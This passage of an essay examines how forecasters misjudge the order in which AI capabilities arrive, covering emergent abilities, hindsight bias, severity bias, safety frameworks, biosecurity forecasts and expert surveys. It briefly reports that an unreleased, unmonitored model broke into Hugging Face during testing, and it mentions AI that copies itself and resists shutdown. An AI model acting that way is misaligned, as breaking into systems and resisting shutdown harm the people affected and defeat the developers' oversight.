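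These experiments lend some support to Forethought's suspicion that the silent intelligence explosion gets too much attention because it is easy to picture. People can imagine it by adding one new thing to today's governments, companies and jobs, whereas imagining a turbocharged economy means changing all of them at once. However, Forethought hasn't measured this effect, and the silent path also strikes many people as absurd. Being easy to picture doesn't make it unlikely. The suspicion is a reason to look for better evidence about the silent path, but it doesn't show how much forecasters should change its probability.

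### Whether capabilities emerge without warning

Some surprises might be unavoidable if capabilities appear without warning as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero below about 2 × 10²² training operations, and Google's LaMDA models did so below about 10²³.

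GPT-3 needed about 2 × 10²² training operations to add three-digit numbers and about 3 × 10²³ to add four- or five-digit numbers. Forecasters could have predicted that order, since longer sums are plainly harder, even if the amounts were unpredictable. The amounts are also imprecise because they come from neighbouring GPT-3 models, with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The true requirement for the longer sums could be anywhere between the two figures.

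Researchers can easily mistake a capability that hasn't emerged yet for one that never will. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault and proposed trying a different one. Google's later model PaLM beat chance without that redesign, using about eight times as much training computation.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that harsh scoring creates most of the jumps. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets an entire answer of L digits right with probability

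accuracy = p^L

| Chance that each digit is right | Average wrong digits out of 5 | All 5 digits right | All 20 digits right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% | 0.08% |
| 85% | 0.75 | 44% | 4% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 0.05 | 95% | 82% |

The second column shows steady progress, while the last shows almost none until the model is already very good at single digits. On a test with a hundred questions, the model would probably score zero in the first two rows.

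When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models more arithmetic questions, even the small models scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, two all-or-nothing scoring methods accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. LaMDA's sudden jumps in performance disappeared when the researchers switched to a score that gives credit for putting some probability on the right answer. They could also make image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them harshly.

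This explains many of the jumps but doesn't let anyone forecast them. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist quoted in Quanta Magazine, objected that the paper doesn't explain which measures will show a jump, or when. Wei and colleagues had already found that small models were improving even while their scores stayed near random, but this hadn't let them predict where the scores would rise. Stanford HAI, an AI institute at Schaeffer's university, nevertheless headed its description of the work "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", which claims far more than the experiments showed.

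Some jumps also appear when scoring is continuous rather than right-or-wrong. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that scores on two large sets of exam questions began to rise only once pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even when the score was the probability the model assigned to the right answer.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for a cause inside the models. They studied language models of five sizes, with ten training runs per size that differed only in their random starting point. On a task that required copying a pattern, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply. The jump happened at different times in different runs, and some of the smaller models never made it. Larger models learned the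 task earlier on average, and at the two largest sizes all ten runs learned it.

The jump coincided with the model learning which earlier words to attend to. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, that version could do most of the task too. In a separate puzzle with several similar parts, different runs learned the parts in different orders. Chance may therefore decide which of two equally hard skills a model learns first. But these models had at most 410 million parameters, and the tasks were tiny. Drafting a contract combines many skills, so much of the randomness probably averages out.

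Attempts to predict jumps in advance have had partial success. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18, or 39%. On the rest it jumped, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) had more success with 25 training datasets, using measures that give partial credit to predict results on five well-known benchmarks with over 80% success from models trained with 0.01% of the target computation. That work was meant to help developers choose between datasets, which is easier than predicting when a capability will first appear. Researchers can also train small models further on examples of a task, which makes the jump appear at a smaller scale, and then fit a law to that shift.

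*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that predictions work less well outside controlled experiments, partly because of differences in later training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) makes the boldest claim, promising in its full title forecasts for individual random starting points, with calibrated ranges. Such forecasts would help a developer training a model more than someone ranking capabilities years ahead.

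Unpredictable jumps should make forecasters less confident about which capability comes first, but they don't favour either one. If the jumps double the standard deviation of both requirements in the example, and the correlation stays at 0.8, the probability that contract drafting comes first falls from 0.94 to 0.79. More uncertainty of this kind would move the probability closer to 0.50, but never below it.

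### Smooth progress and sudden usefulness

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability is still emergent if a finer measure shows steady improvement. The answer hardly matters to someone who wants to use the ability. All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes appropriate, because a program with one fatal mistake doesn't run.

Suppose a programming job has 20 steps and the AI has to get every step right. An engineer saves 60 minutes when it succeeds and loses 40 minutes finding and fixing the errors when it fails, so the AI is worth using once it succeeds more than 40% of the time. At 95% reliability per step, it succeeds 36% of the time and the engineer loses an average of 4 minutes a job. At 99%, it succeeds 82% of the time and the engineer saves an average of 42 minutes. If errors halve every six months, the AI improves from 95% to 99% in 14 months.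 An engineer who gave up on the earlier version would be surprised by the later one unless they had tracked the errors per step, which fell at a steady rate.

The time it takes to repair a mistake can also determine which use comes first. If a mistake takes 40 minutes to repair in one 20-step job and nine hours in another, the AI has to succeed 90% of the time to be worth using for the second job. Starting from 95% reliability per step, it becomes useful for the first job after about a month and for the second after about 20 months. Anyone who knew the repair times could have predicted this order, even though both uses might seem to arrive suddenly.

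### Remembering forecasts as better than they were

After an event, people tend to believe they expected it all along. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) tested this hindsight bias using President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Before a trip, Israeli students estimated the probability of 15 possible outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. After the trip, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall their original estimates, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten.

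When the students believed an event had happened, they usually remembered giving it a higher probability than they really had. This was true of 67% of them after about two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For events they believed hadn't happened, the bias was too small to distinguish from chance. The students seldom thought that anything had surprised them very much.

Raising a probability after the event can be reasonable. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue, and putting each ball back. If the first four draws produce two of each colour, the chance that the next is blue is 50%. If it is blue, the urn probably contains more blue balls than red, so 50% now looks a little low. But a forecaster who said 50% and later remembers having said 60% is mistaken.

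Hindsight bias is less well established than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three replications of a related experiment from 1975. One, with 890 participants, found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and the other two failed to replicate the result.

Forecasters who misremember their predictions can miss the surprises that would reveal a bias. If an event happens and its forecaster remembers giving it a 30% chance instead of 10%, the surprise falls from 3.3 bits to 1.7. Misremembering also makes other people's failures to predict an event look careless. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* describes its author's failure to foresee that companies would connect general AI systems to the internet long before those systems were superhuman, and considers whether this only seemed obvious afterwards. A reader pointed to publications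 from 2015 and 2018 that had discussed the commercial pressure to do so. It was evidently possible to foresee this, but when enough people make predictions, someone will usually be right.

### One surprise and many

Forecasters can also learn too much from a single surprise. If someone gives ten independent events a 10% chance each, the probability that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A forecaster who never had such a surprise would probably be overestimating the chance of unlikely events.

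If a forecaster gives ten events a 10% chance each and only one happens, the nine that didn't happen are evidence too. The event that happened was three times as likely if each event really had a 30% chance, so someone who looks only at that event will conclude that the forecasts were too low. But exactly one event out of ten is about three times as likely if the chances were 10% than if they were 30%.

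| Events that happen out of 10 | Probability if each has a 10% chance | Probability if each has a 30% chance | Better supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 12% | 10%, by a factor of 3.2 |
| 2 | 19% | 23% | 30%, by a factor of 1.2 |
| 3 | 6% | 27% | 30%, by a factor of 4.6 |
| 4 | 1% | 20% | 30%, by a factor of 18 |

Repeated surprises are stronger evidence of bias than a single surprise, especially when they are all in the same direction. A capability should arrive before a forecaster's median date half the time, so one early arrival is only 1 bit of surprise. If the errors are independent, the probability that eight capabilities in a row arrive early is 1 in 256. The title of Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* suggests that people who forecast AI progress have had runs like this.

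However, the errors are rarely independent. If they have a correlation of 0.8, as in the earlier example, the probability that all eight capabilities arrive early is about 25%. The run may then result from one mistake, such as assuming too low a growth rate for effective compute, and that mistake needn't affect the predicted order. To find out whether the order is wrong, a forecaster has to count how often the capability expected second arrived first.

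## Mistaking a capability that is hard to mitigate for one that comes early

People would find it hard to defend themselves against AI that could break into well-protected computers on its own or help an amateur make a dangerous virus. That is a good reason to prepare early, but it is no evidence that AI will gain these abilities before others, because a lack of defences doesn't reduce the effective compute they require or provide the laboratories they depend on.

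### What severity should change

Severity belongs in the decision about what to prepare for. One way to include it is to calculate the expected loss, which is the probability of a capability multiplied by the harm that remains after mitigation:

expected loss = p × H × (1 − m)

Here p is the probability that the capability arrives within the planning period, H is the harm it would do without mitigation, and m is the share of that harm that mitigation removes. The figures in this example are invented.

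| | Forging invoices that fool most companies | Shutting down a national power grid | The same, with spare equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability within three years | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Harm without mitigation | $10 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Share removed by mitigation | 90% | 20% | 95% |
| Expected loss | $0.8 billion | $8 billion | $0.5 billion |

The grid attack deserves more attention at first, although it is only an eighth as likely as the forged invoices. If grid operators then buy enough spare equipment to restore power within hours, the attack's expected loss falls below that of the invoices. Its probability stays at 10%, because spare transformers don't make the attack any harder for AI to learn.

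Priority also depends on how much of the loss an effort would prevent. If nothing could reduce the harm from an attack, the only useful work would be to delay or prevent the capability itself.

Unlikely events can have very large expected losses. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers AI that enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The report estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. At about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, that is 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. The calculation assumes that AI has the capability, so the death toll doesn't show when AI will get it.

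### Whether severe outcomes seem likelier

Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) argue in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that strong emotions lead people to neglect probability and exaggerate the benefits of preventing a fearsome risk. Someone could make that mistake and still give an accurate probability when asked. Psychologists have tested separately whether people also give an outcome a higher probability because it is severe.

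*Estimating the probability of negative events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) used a task in which everyone could see the true probability. Internet volunteers looked at a picture of an orchard, with 2,236 coloured circles for apple trees, and estimated the chance that a farmer's daughter picking at random would get a bad apple. Some read that the bad apples tasted sour, others that they were fatally poisonous. Those who read about poison gave higher estimates, whether bad trees were rare, common or nearly everywhere.

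The researchers found the effect again in two repeat experiments, but it was small. Severity accounted for about 9% of the variation between participants in the first experiment, 4% in the second and 2% in the third.

Harris's doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability* (2009), covers the same research and also describes two experiments that found no effect. In one, participants looked at a map and judged how likely a falling bomb was to miss a river and hit land. They gave similar answers whether the land was a crowded city or empty fields. The published paper reports the other five experiments.

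Harris thinks the difference is whether people can control the outcome. A farmer can keep a child out of an orchard, but nobody can steer a bomb that has already fallen from a plane. Two further experiments supported this, since severe outcomes seemed more likely only when people could still do something about them.

Weber had proposed an explanation in 1994, based on asymmetric loss. If underestimating a danger does more harm than overestimating it, someone who is unsure of the probability has reason to err high. Erring high makes sense only if the estimate might lead to action. Four experiments on good outcomes found no effect, which also fits Weber's explanation.

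Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, proposed a more general effect: people mistake their own emotional arousal about an outcome for a sign that it is likely. De Molière and Harris (2016), in *Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis*, couldn't reproduce his results, and their combined analysis favoured there being no effect.

Verbal forecasts are harder to interpret. Harris describes one study in which people assigned higher numerical probabilities to phrases such as "it is possible" when the event was severe, and another that found the opposite. A warning that AI "could" soon help make a pathogen may therefore mean different things to different readers.

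Fear alone is probably a minor cause of mistakes about the order of arrival. At most levels, the orchard effect was only a few percentage points, and it disappeared when nobody could act. But these participants were judging a proportion they could see. Forecasters are much less certain about a training requirement, so they have far more room to err on the side of caution.

### How a planning date becomes a forecast

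In the earlier example, contract drafting needs 2 orders of magnitude more effective compute than today's frontier and chip design needs 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a planner worries that AI able to design its own chips would be hard to control, and that each year of preparing too late would be about five times as harmful as a year of preparing too early.

The planner should then choose a date that chip design has only about a one-in-six chance of arriving before. In general, if being late is c times as bad as being early, the best date to plan for is one that the capability has a 1 / (1 + c) chance of arriving before. A one-in-six chance corresponds to a requirement one standard deviation below the best guess, or 2 orders of magnitude instead of 3. At tenfold growth a year, the planner should be ready by year 2, though the best guess for when the capability arrives is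 still year 3.

Planning for chip design to arrive in year 2 is sensible. But if a colleague reads "year 2" as a best guess, chip design will seem to need a tenth of the effective compute previously estimated, only because it is frightening. The forecast then puts chip design level with contract drafting, and the probability that contract drafting comes first falls to 0.50.

| Orders of magnitude taken off chip design | Contract drafting first, independent errors | Contract drafting first, correlation of 0.8 |
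|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

When a forecaster compares two capabilities, errors shared by both estimates cancel, but a bias that lowers the estimated requirements of only the more frightening one does not, so a more confident forecaster loses more from it. Asking more forecasters won't remove the bias if they all worry about the same capability.

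OpenAI's statements about its Astra model show the difference between a reason to act and a best guess. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) concluded that the model did have them. The company was right to take precautions in August, and doing so would have been just as reasonable if the later tests had found nothing, but "cannot rule out" was a much weaker claim than the one it made in September.

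### Capabilities chosen because they are dangerous

A forecaster can pick up the same bias without being afraid of anything, simply by starting from a developer's safety framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for the capabilities the company tracks most closely:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable way for the capability to cause severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can test for it.
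- **Severe:** it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to repair it.

None of these criteria concerns whether the capability will come before others. Even "plausible" requires only a route to harm, not a date. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the criteria as a way to decide what the company should prepare for in advance.

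Three categories meet all five criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI puts others, such as AI that copies itself and resists shutdown, in a separate research group, partly because it can't yet measure them rigorously. A capability can therefore be left off the main list because there is no good test for it, even if it might arrive soon. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework covers only specific, measurable threats that meet every criterion.

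The April 2025 version also stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. That decision was about which risks to track and would have been a poor guide to when AI would become persuasive. Within about a year, AI was changing more minds than elite debaters in text conversations.

The framework was still in use in late 2026, though OpenAI plans to replace much of it. In May, OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company announced a rewrite in August because the document, most of which dates from 2023, no longer suited its newest systems. The September decision about Astra still relied on the existing thresholds.

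Frameworks like this affect what researchers test, and therefore what they notice. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, calculate how likely tests are to detect that an AI system has passed a threshold. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level beyond the threshold, the formula is

probability of detection = 1 − e^(−k × d)

where d is how far the system has passed the threshold and k is the sensitivity of the tests. Bova and colleagues use a single scale of danger, but the same formula can show what happens when researchers test one capability much more than another. Let d be the number of years since each capability arrived, and suppose k is 0.5 for contract drafting, which few people test, and 2 for chip design, which worries them.

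| | Contract drafting | Chip design |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives | Year 2 | Year 3 |
| Chance that tests detect it within a year | 39% | 86% |
| Average delay before detection | 2 years | 6 months |
| Average date of detection | Year 4 | Year 3.5 |

Contract drafting arrives a year before chip design, but on average tests detect it six months after they detect chip design. A forecaster who learned from the detection dates would conclude that dangerous capabilities such as chip design tend to come early.

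Bova and colleagues note that safety researchers and testing organisations expect more severe capabilities to be harder for AI to achieve. If they are right, a capability's severity is weak evidence that it will arrive later.

### Forecasts of biological risk

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. It asked them separately about dates, risks and safeguards. They estimated the risk that people would, deliberately or by accident, cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000.

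| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures to stop users bypassing AI companies' restrictions, and laws requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. They removed about 89% of the added risk. These experts therefore thought the capability was very dangerous but fairly easy to mitigate, and a single rating of how worrying it was would not have separated those two judgments.

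Participants forecast dates that were far too late. Most expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. AI had probably also met a second standard, which was to give strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

The two risk estimates also show how unlikely an early arrival seemed. The 1.5% estimate assumed that AI would pass the virology test in early 2026. A consistent forecaster who gave both that estimate and an overall risk of 0.3% could put the chance of AI passing by then at 20% at most, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Group medians don't have to obey this limit, but the figures are consistent with the late dates.

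The institute concluded that biosecurity experts were underestimating what AI could already do. Fear should have led them to overestimate it. A reader who assumed the experts were alarmists and moved their dates even later would have made the forecasts less accurate.

OpenAI made a similar mistake with cybersecurity, although it had long tracked the risk. During testing in 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's capabilities.

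### Answering questions and working in a laboratory

A second study found an error in the other direction. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of an experiment with 153 beginners (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Over eight weeks, the beginners tried to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Everyone could use the internet, and one group could also use AI models from the summer of 2025, some with their biosecurity restrictions removed. The table shows the share of each group that completed all three tasks.

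| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median prediction overall | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |

AI made no statistically significant difference. The forecasters had expected this practical capability too early, while those in the first study had expected the written one too late.

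Fear doesn't explain the errors well. The virologists also greatly overestimated how well the group without AI would do, so much of their mistake was underestimating how hard laboratory work is for beginners. People who have spent years growing cells may have forgotten how difficult it was to learn. The success rates were low and the groups of forecasters were small, so the comparison between forecasters is only suggestive.

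AI could therefore troubleshoot virology experiments on paper before it could reliably help a beginner do the lab work. A forecaster who gave both a single date as "bioweapons capability" would have been wrong about at least one. This mistake is easy to make because both capabilities belong to the same frightening category.

The forecasters responded reasonably to this evidence. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 didn't change it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later experiment in which AI made beginners five times as successful, the median forecaster put the risk at 0.7%. Forecasters should revise their estimates of risk when they get new evidence about a capability, but they shouldn't use the size of the risk to predict when the capability will arrive.

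### When danger is evidence about the order

Forecasters have good reason to give severity some weight, because attackers and states may invest more in a capability that their targets can't defend against, and investment can make it arrive sooner. A government might pay experts to write training examples, for instance, or build a simulator in which AI can practise.

In the example, a government would need to raise effective compute for chip design tenfold above the general trend for it to arrive as early as contract drafting. Small groups of attackers could hardly do this, though a wealthy state might. A forecaster should therefore look for signs of this investment, such as budgets and hiring. Without them, a capability's usefulness as a weapon is weak evidence that it will come early.

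Developers can also delay a capability because it is dangerous. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development when a model reaches a Critical threshold, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training for deployment in August 2026 and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computation the company needs, which makes its most capable models more expensive to train and run. These measures can delay affordable versions and widespread use even when they come too late to prevent a first demonstration.

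Developers can also influence who gets a dangerous capability first. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage. The company wants defenders to find and fix weaknesses before the ability to attack becomes widely available. If this works, large-scale defensive use will come before large-scale offensive use, partly because people feared the attacks.

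Cybersecurity and biology are both on OpenAI's list because of the harm they could do, but AI has advanced much further in cybersecurity. By September 2026, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In the summer of 2025, AI hadn't measurably helped beginners in a laboratory. Some of the difference comes from comparing models a year apart, but a program can also check within seconds whether a cyberattack works, while growing cells takes days and needs equipment and skilled people. These differences in testing would lead a forecaster to expect cyberattacks first, and considering the severity of the harm would add little to that forecast.

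### Earlier false alarms

People sometimes make the opposite mistake and conclude that a dangerous capability is far away because earlier warnings about it did not come true. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* counters this with the example of a doctor whose patient is taking an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 milligrams might not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 and 500 milligrams. The patient decides that the doctor is always wrong, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

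The doctor warned only that each dose might kill, so a dose that turned out to be safe is weak evidence against the doctor's judgment. Astral Codex Ten applies the same reasoning to people who worried about AI models trained with 10²³ operations, then 10²⁴, then 10²⁵. It was still reasonable to check the third after the first two proved safe.

How much trust someone should lose depends on the probability they gave. Suppose we start with even odds between a forecaster who gives each new model some chance of being dangerous and a sceptic who gives it none.

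| Chance the forecaster gave each time | Probability that the forecaster is right after 3 false alarms | After 10 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48.5% | 45% |
| 10% | 42% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.1% | Almost 0 |

People who repeatedly warn of a 2% chance of disaster lose hardly any credibility when it doesn't happen, but those who keep calling it nearly certain soon lose almost all of theirs. Public warnings about AI seldom include a probability, so alarmists can later claim they meant 2%, and critics can claim the alarmists meant 90%.

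The doctor's argument also holds only if the danger grows. A large enough dose of any drug is toxic, and according to Astral Codex Ten, it would be surprising if AI never became able to hack important systems or help terrorists. The essay contrasts this with someone who warns before every election that the winners will abolish democracy. The chance of that doesn't rise with each election, so repeated false alarms should gradually reduce our trust in the warnings.

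If we expect AI to reach a capability's requirement eventually, a false alarm moves the forecast only slightly later. In the example, chip design has about a 2% chance of arriving in the first year and, if it doesn't, a 14% chance in the second. If it still hasn't arrived after two years, the average estimate of its requirement rises from 3 orders of magnitude to about 3.3, which delays the expected date by three or four months. But the chance that it arrives in the third year is now 41%, so a warning that year is more likely to be right than the earlier ones, even if it comes from someone who was wrong both times.

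## How past forecasts of the order turned out, and how to improve them

AI researchers have predicted dates for specific capabilities for at least a decade, and enough of those capabilities have arrived to check the predicted order as well as the dates. The researchers ranked most pairs of capabilities correctly, even when their dates were wrong by decades. Their worst mistakes were expecting some physical skills and games too early and mathematics too late.

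### Three surveys of AI researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers on when AI would reach 32 milestones. Grace and other colleagues repeated the survey in 2022, with 738 researchers, and in 2023, with 2,778. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 results. All three surveys defined a milestone as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to.

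The table shows the year by which respondents gave each milestone a 50% chance.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds, a video game | 2019 | 2024 | By 2033 | Not by 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2027 | By 2033 | 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | 2027 | By 2033 | Not yet |
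| Write simple Python programs | 2024 | 2025 | By 2033 | 2021 |
| Write a good school history essay | 2026 | 2025 | By 2033 | 2023 |
| Write a best-selling novel or story | 2049 | 2032 | By 2033 | Not by 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2027 | By 2033 | By 2026 |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2037 | 2045 | 2026 |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | – | – | 2050 | 2026 |
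| Install the wiring in a new house | – | – | 2040 | Not yet |
| Do the whole job of an AI researcher | 2096–2140 | – | – | Not yet |

Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* is the source for the 2022 dates and the arrivals up to 2023. The range for AI researchers covers the separate medians for respondents educated in Europe, Asia and North America. The Putnam date is an upper limit, because AI hadn't matched the best contestants by 2023 but was proving much harder theorems by 2026.

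The largest errors were in mathematics. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in October 2026, 33 years before the 2016 median forecast for publishable theorems and 19 years before the 2023 median. The Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI a month later, 24 years before the 2023 median forecast for a famous open problem. The 2016 respondents expected AI to do laundry by 2022, which was too early. In late 2026, the best home robots still fail at many household tasks.

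### How to score an order

The simplest way to score a predicted order is by the share of pairs it ranks correctly. A list of n capabilities contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four capabilities make six pairs. Random guessing ranks half of the pairs correctly on average.

Suppose a forecaster expects contract drafting first, then auditing, then chip design, then shelf-stocking. But chip design arrives in year 1, contract drafting in year 2, auditing in year 3 and shelf-stocking in year 5. The forecaster wrongly placed chip design after contract drafting and auditing, but ordered the other four of the six pairs correctly, for a score of 67%.

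Someone who checks before all four have arrived gets a different score.

| Checked at the end of | Arrived so far | Pairs settled | Pairs right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Chip design | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Year 2 | Chip design, contract drafting | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Year 3 | All but shelf-stocking | 6 | 4 | 67% |

A pair is settled once one of its two capabilities arrives before the other. If neither has arrived, counting the pair as right or wrong would be a guess, but leaving it out distorts the score, because every settled pair includes a capability that arrived early. At the end of year 1, for example, the score depends entirely on where the forecaster placed chip design.

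The 2016 column of the survey table has nine milestones, which make 36 pairs. The dates given don't settle the order of 11 pairs. Of the other 25, 18 (72%) came out in the predicted order and 7 in the wrong order. As predicted, essays came before research mathematics, and simple programs came before the Putnam contest.

All seven mistakes involve Angry Birds or laundry. Respondents expected Angry Birds before poker, programming and essays, and laundry before programming, essays, the Putnam contest and publishable theorems. The 17 settled pairs that involve neither milestone were all in the right order. One misplaced milestone can spoil many pairs, so the 25 pairs are far from 25 independent tests. Some pairs were also easy, since hardly anyone would have expected AI to prove publishable theorems before it could write a sorting program.

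The Angry Birds forecast may not have been wrong. The question was whether a leading laboratory could beat the best players within a year if it tried, and perhaps none has tried very hard. AI can now play the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, so a determined team could probably succeed at Angry Birds. Lack of effort is a less likely explanation for the missed laundry forecast, because many companies want to sell a robot that can do laundry.

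Respondents to the 2023 survey made the same kind of mistake. They expected AI to wire a house five years before it could prove publishable theorems and ten years before it could solve a famous mathematical problem. AI did both kinds of mathematics before it could wire a house. Mathematics is easy to check automatically, while wiring a house requires a capable robot.

In 2016, respondents from all three regions expected AI to replace surgeons several decades before AI researchers, an order that also looks likely to prove wrong. In 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked for an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, the most common answers were computer and mathematical jobs. Many respondents may have been thinking of their own work, which people often consider harder to automate than other people's.

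### Better at order than at dates

The 2022 respondents predicted dates much less accurately than those in 2016. By Alexander's count, nine milestones had arrived by 2023, all earlier than the median 2022 forecast. Respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of arriving that early. AI had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the median 2022 forecast for poker was 2027. About three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT reached five more milestones that respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

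Alexander finds a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the order the 2022 respondents expected and the order in which AI reached the milestones. Counting pairs of milestones also allows a comparison with 2016. If we leave out two milestones that Alexander's tables treat inconsistently, AI had reached nine by 2023 and had not reached 21. Pairing each reached milestone with each unreached one gives 189 pairs whose order is known.

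| Survey | Right | Wrong | Tied | Share right, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 107 | 43 | 39 | 71% |
| 2022 | 107 | 41 | 41 | 72% |

The order was therefore no worse in 2022, although the dates were. Neither score is impressive, but both are better than chance.

Alexander's explanation fits this pattern. Respondents seem to have converted a feeling about difficulty into a number of years. They predicted that tasks that sounded easy were about three years away, medium ones five to ten and hard ones about fifty, whatever the year of the survey. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical predicted date moved three years later, half the time that had passed. When people answer this way, their dates become outdated but the order stays much the same.

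A different test also suggests that the order was informative. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The 2016 respondents scored 0.19, which Levermore later revised to 0.21 after reconsidering two milestones.

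Levermore then changed the forecasts to see what made them accurate. Multiplying or dividing the time to every milestone by 1.5 worsened the score to about 0.26 or 0.27. Shuffling the dates randomly among the milestones worsened it to 0.31, more than either change in pace, though Levermore tried only one shuffle. Even so, AI had progressed faster than predicted in text and coding and more slowly in games and robotics, the same pattern as in the nine milestones.

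### How much the wording matters

In the 2023 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. They gave the same chance that every occupation could be automated by 2116, 69 years later. Both definitions required machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people, and in both cases respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

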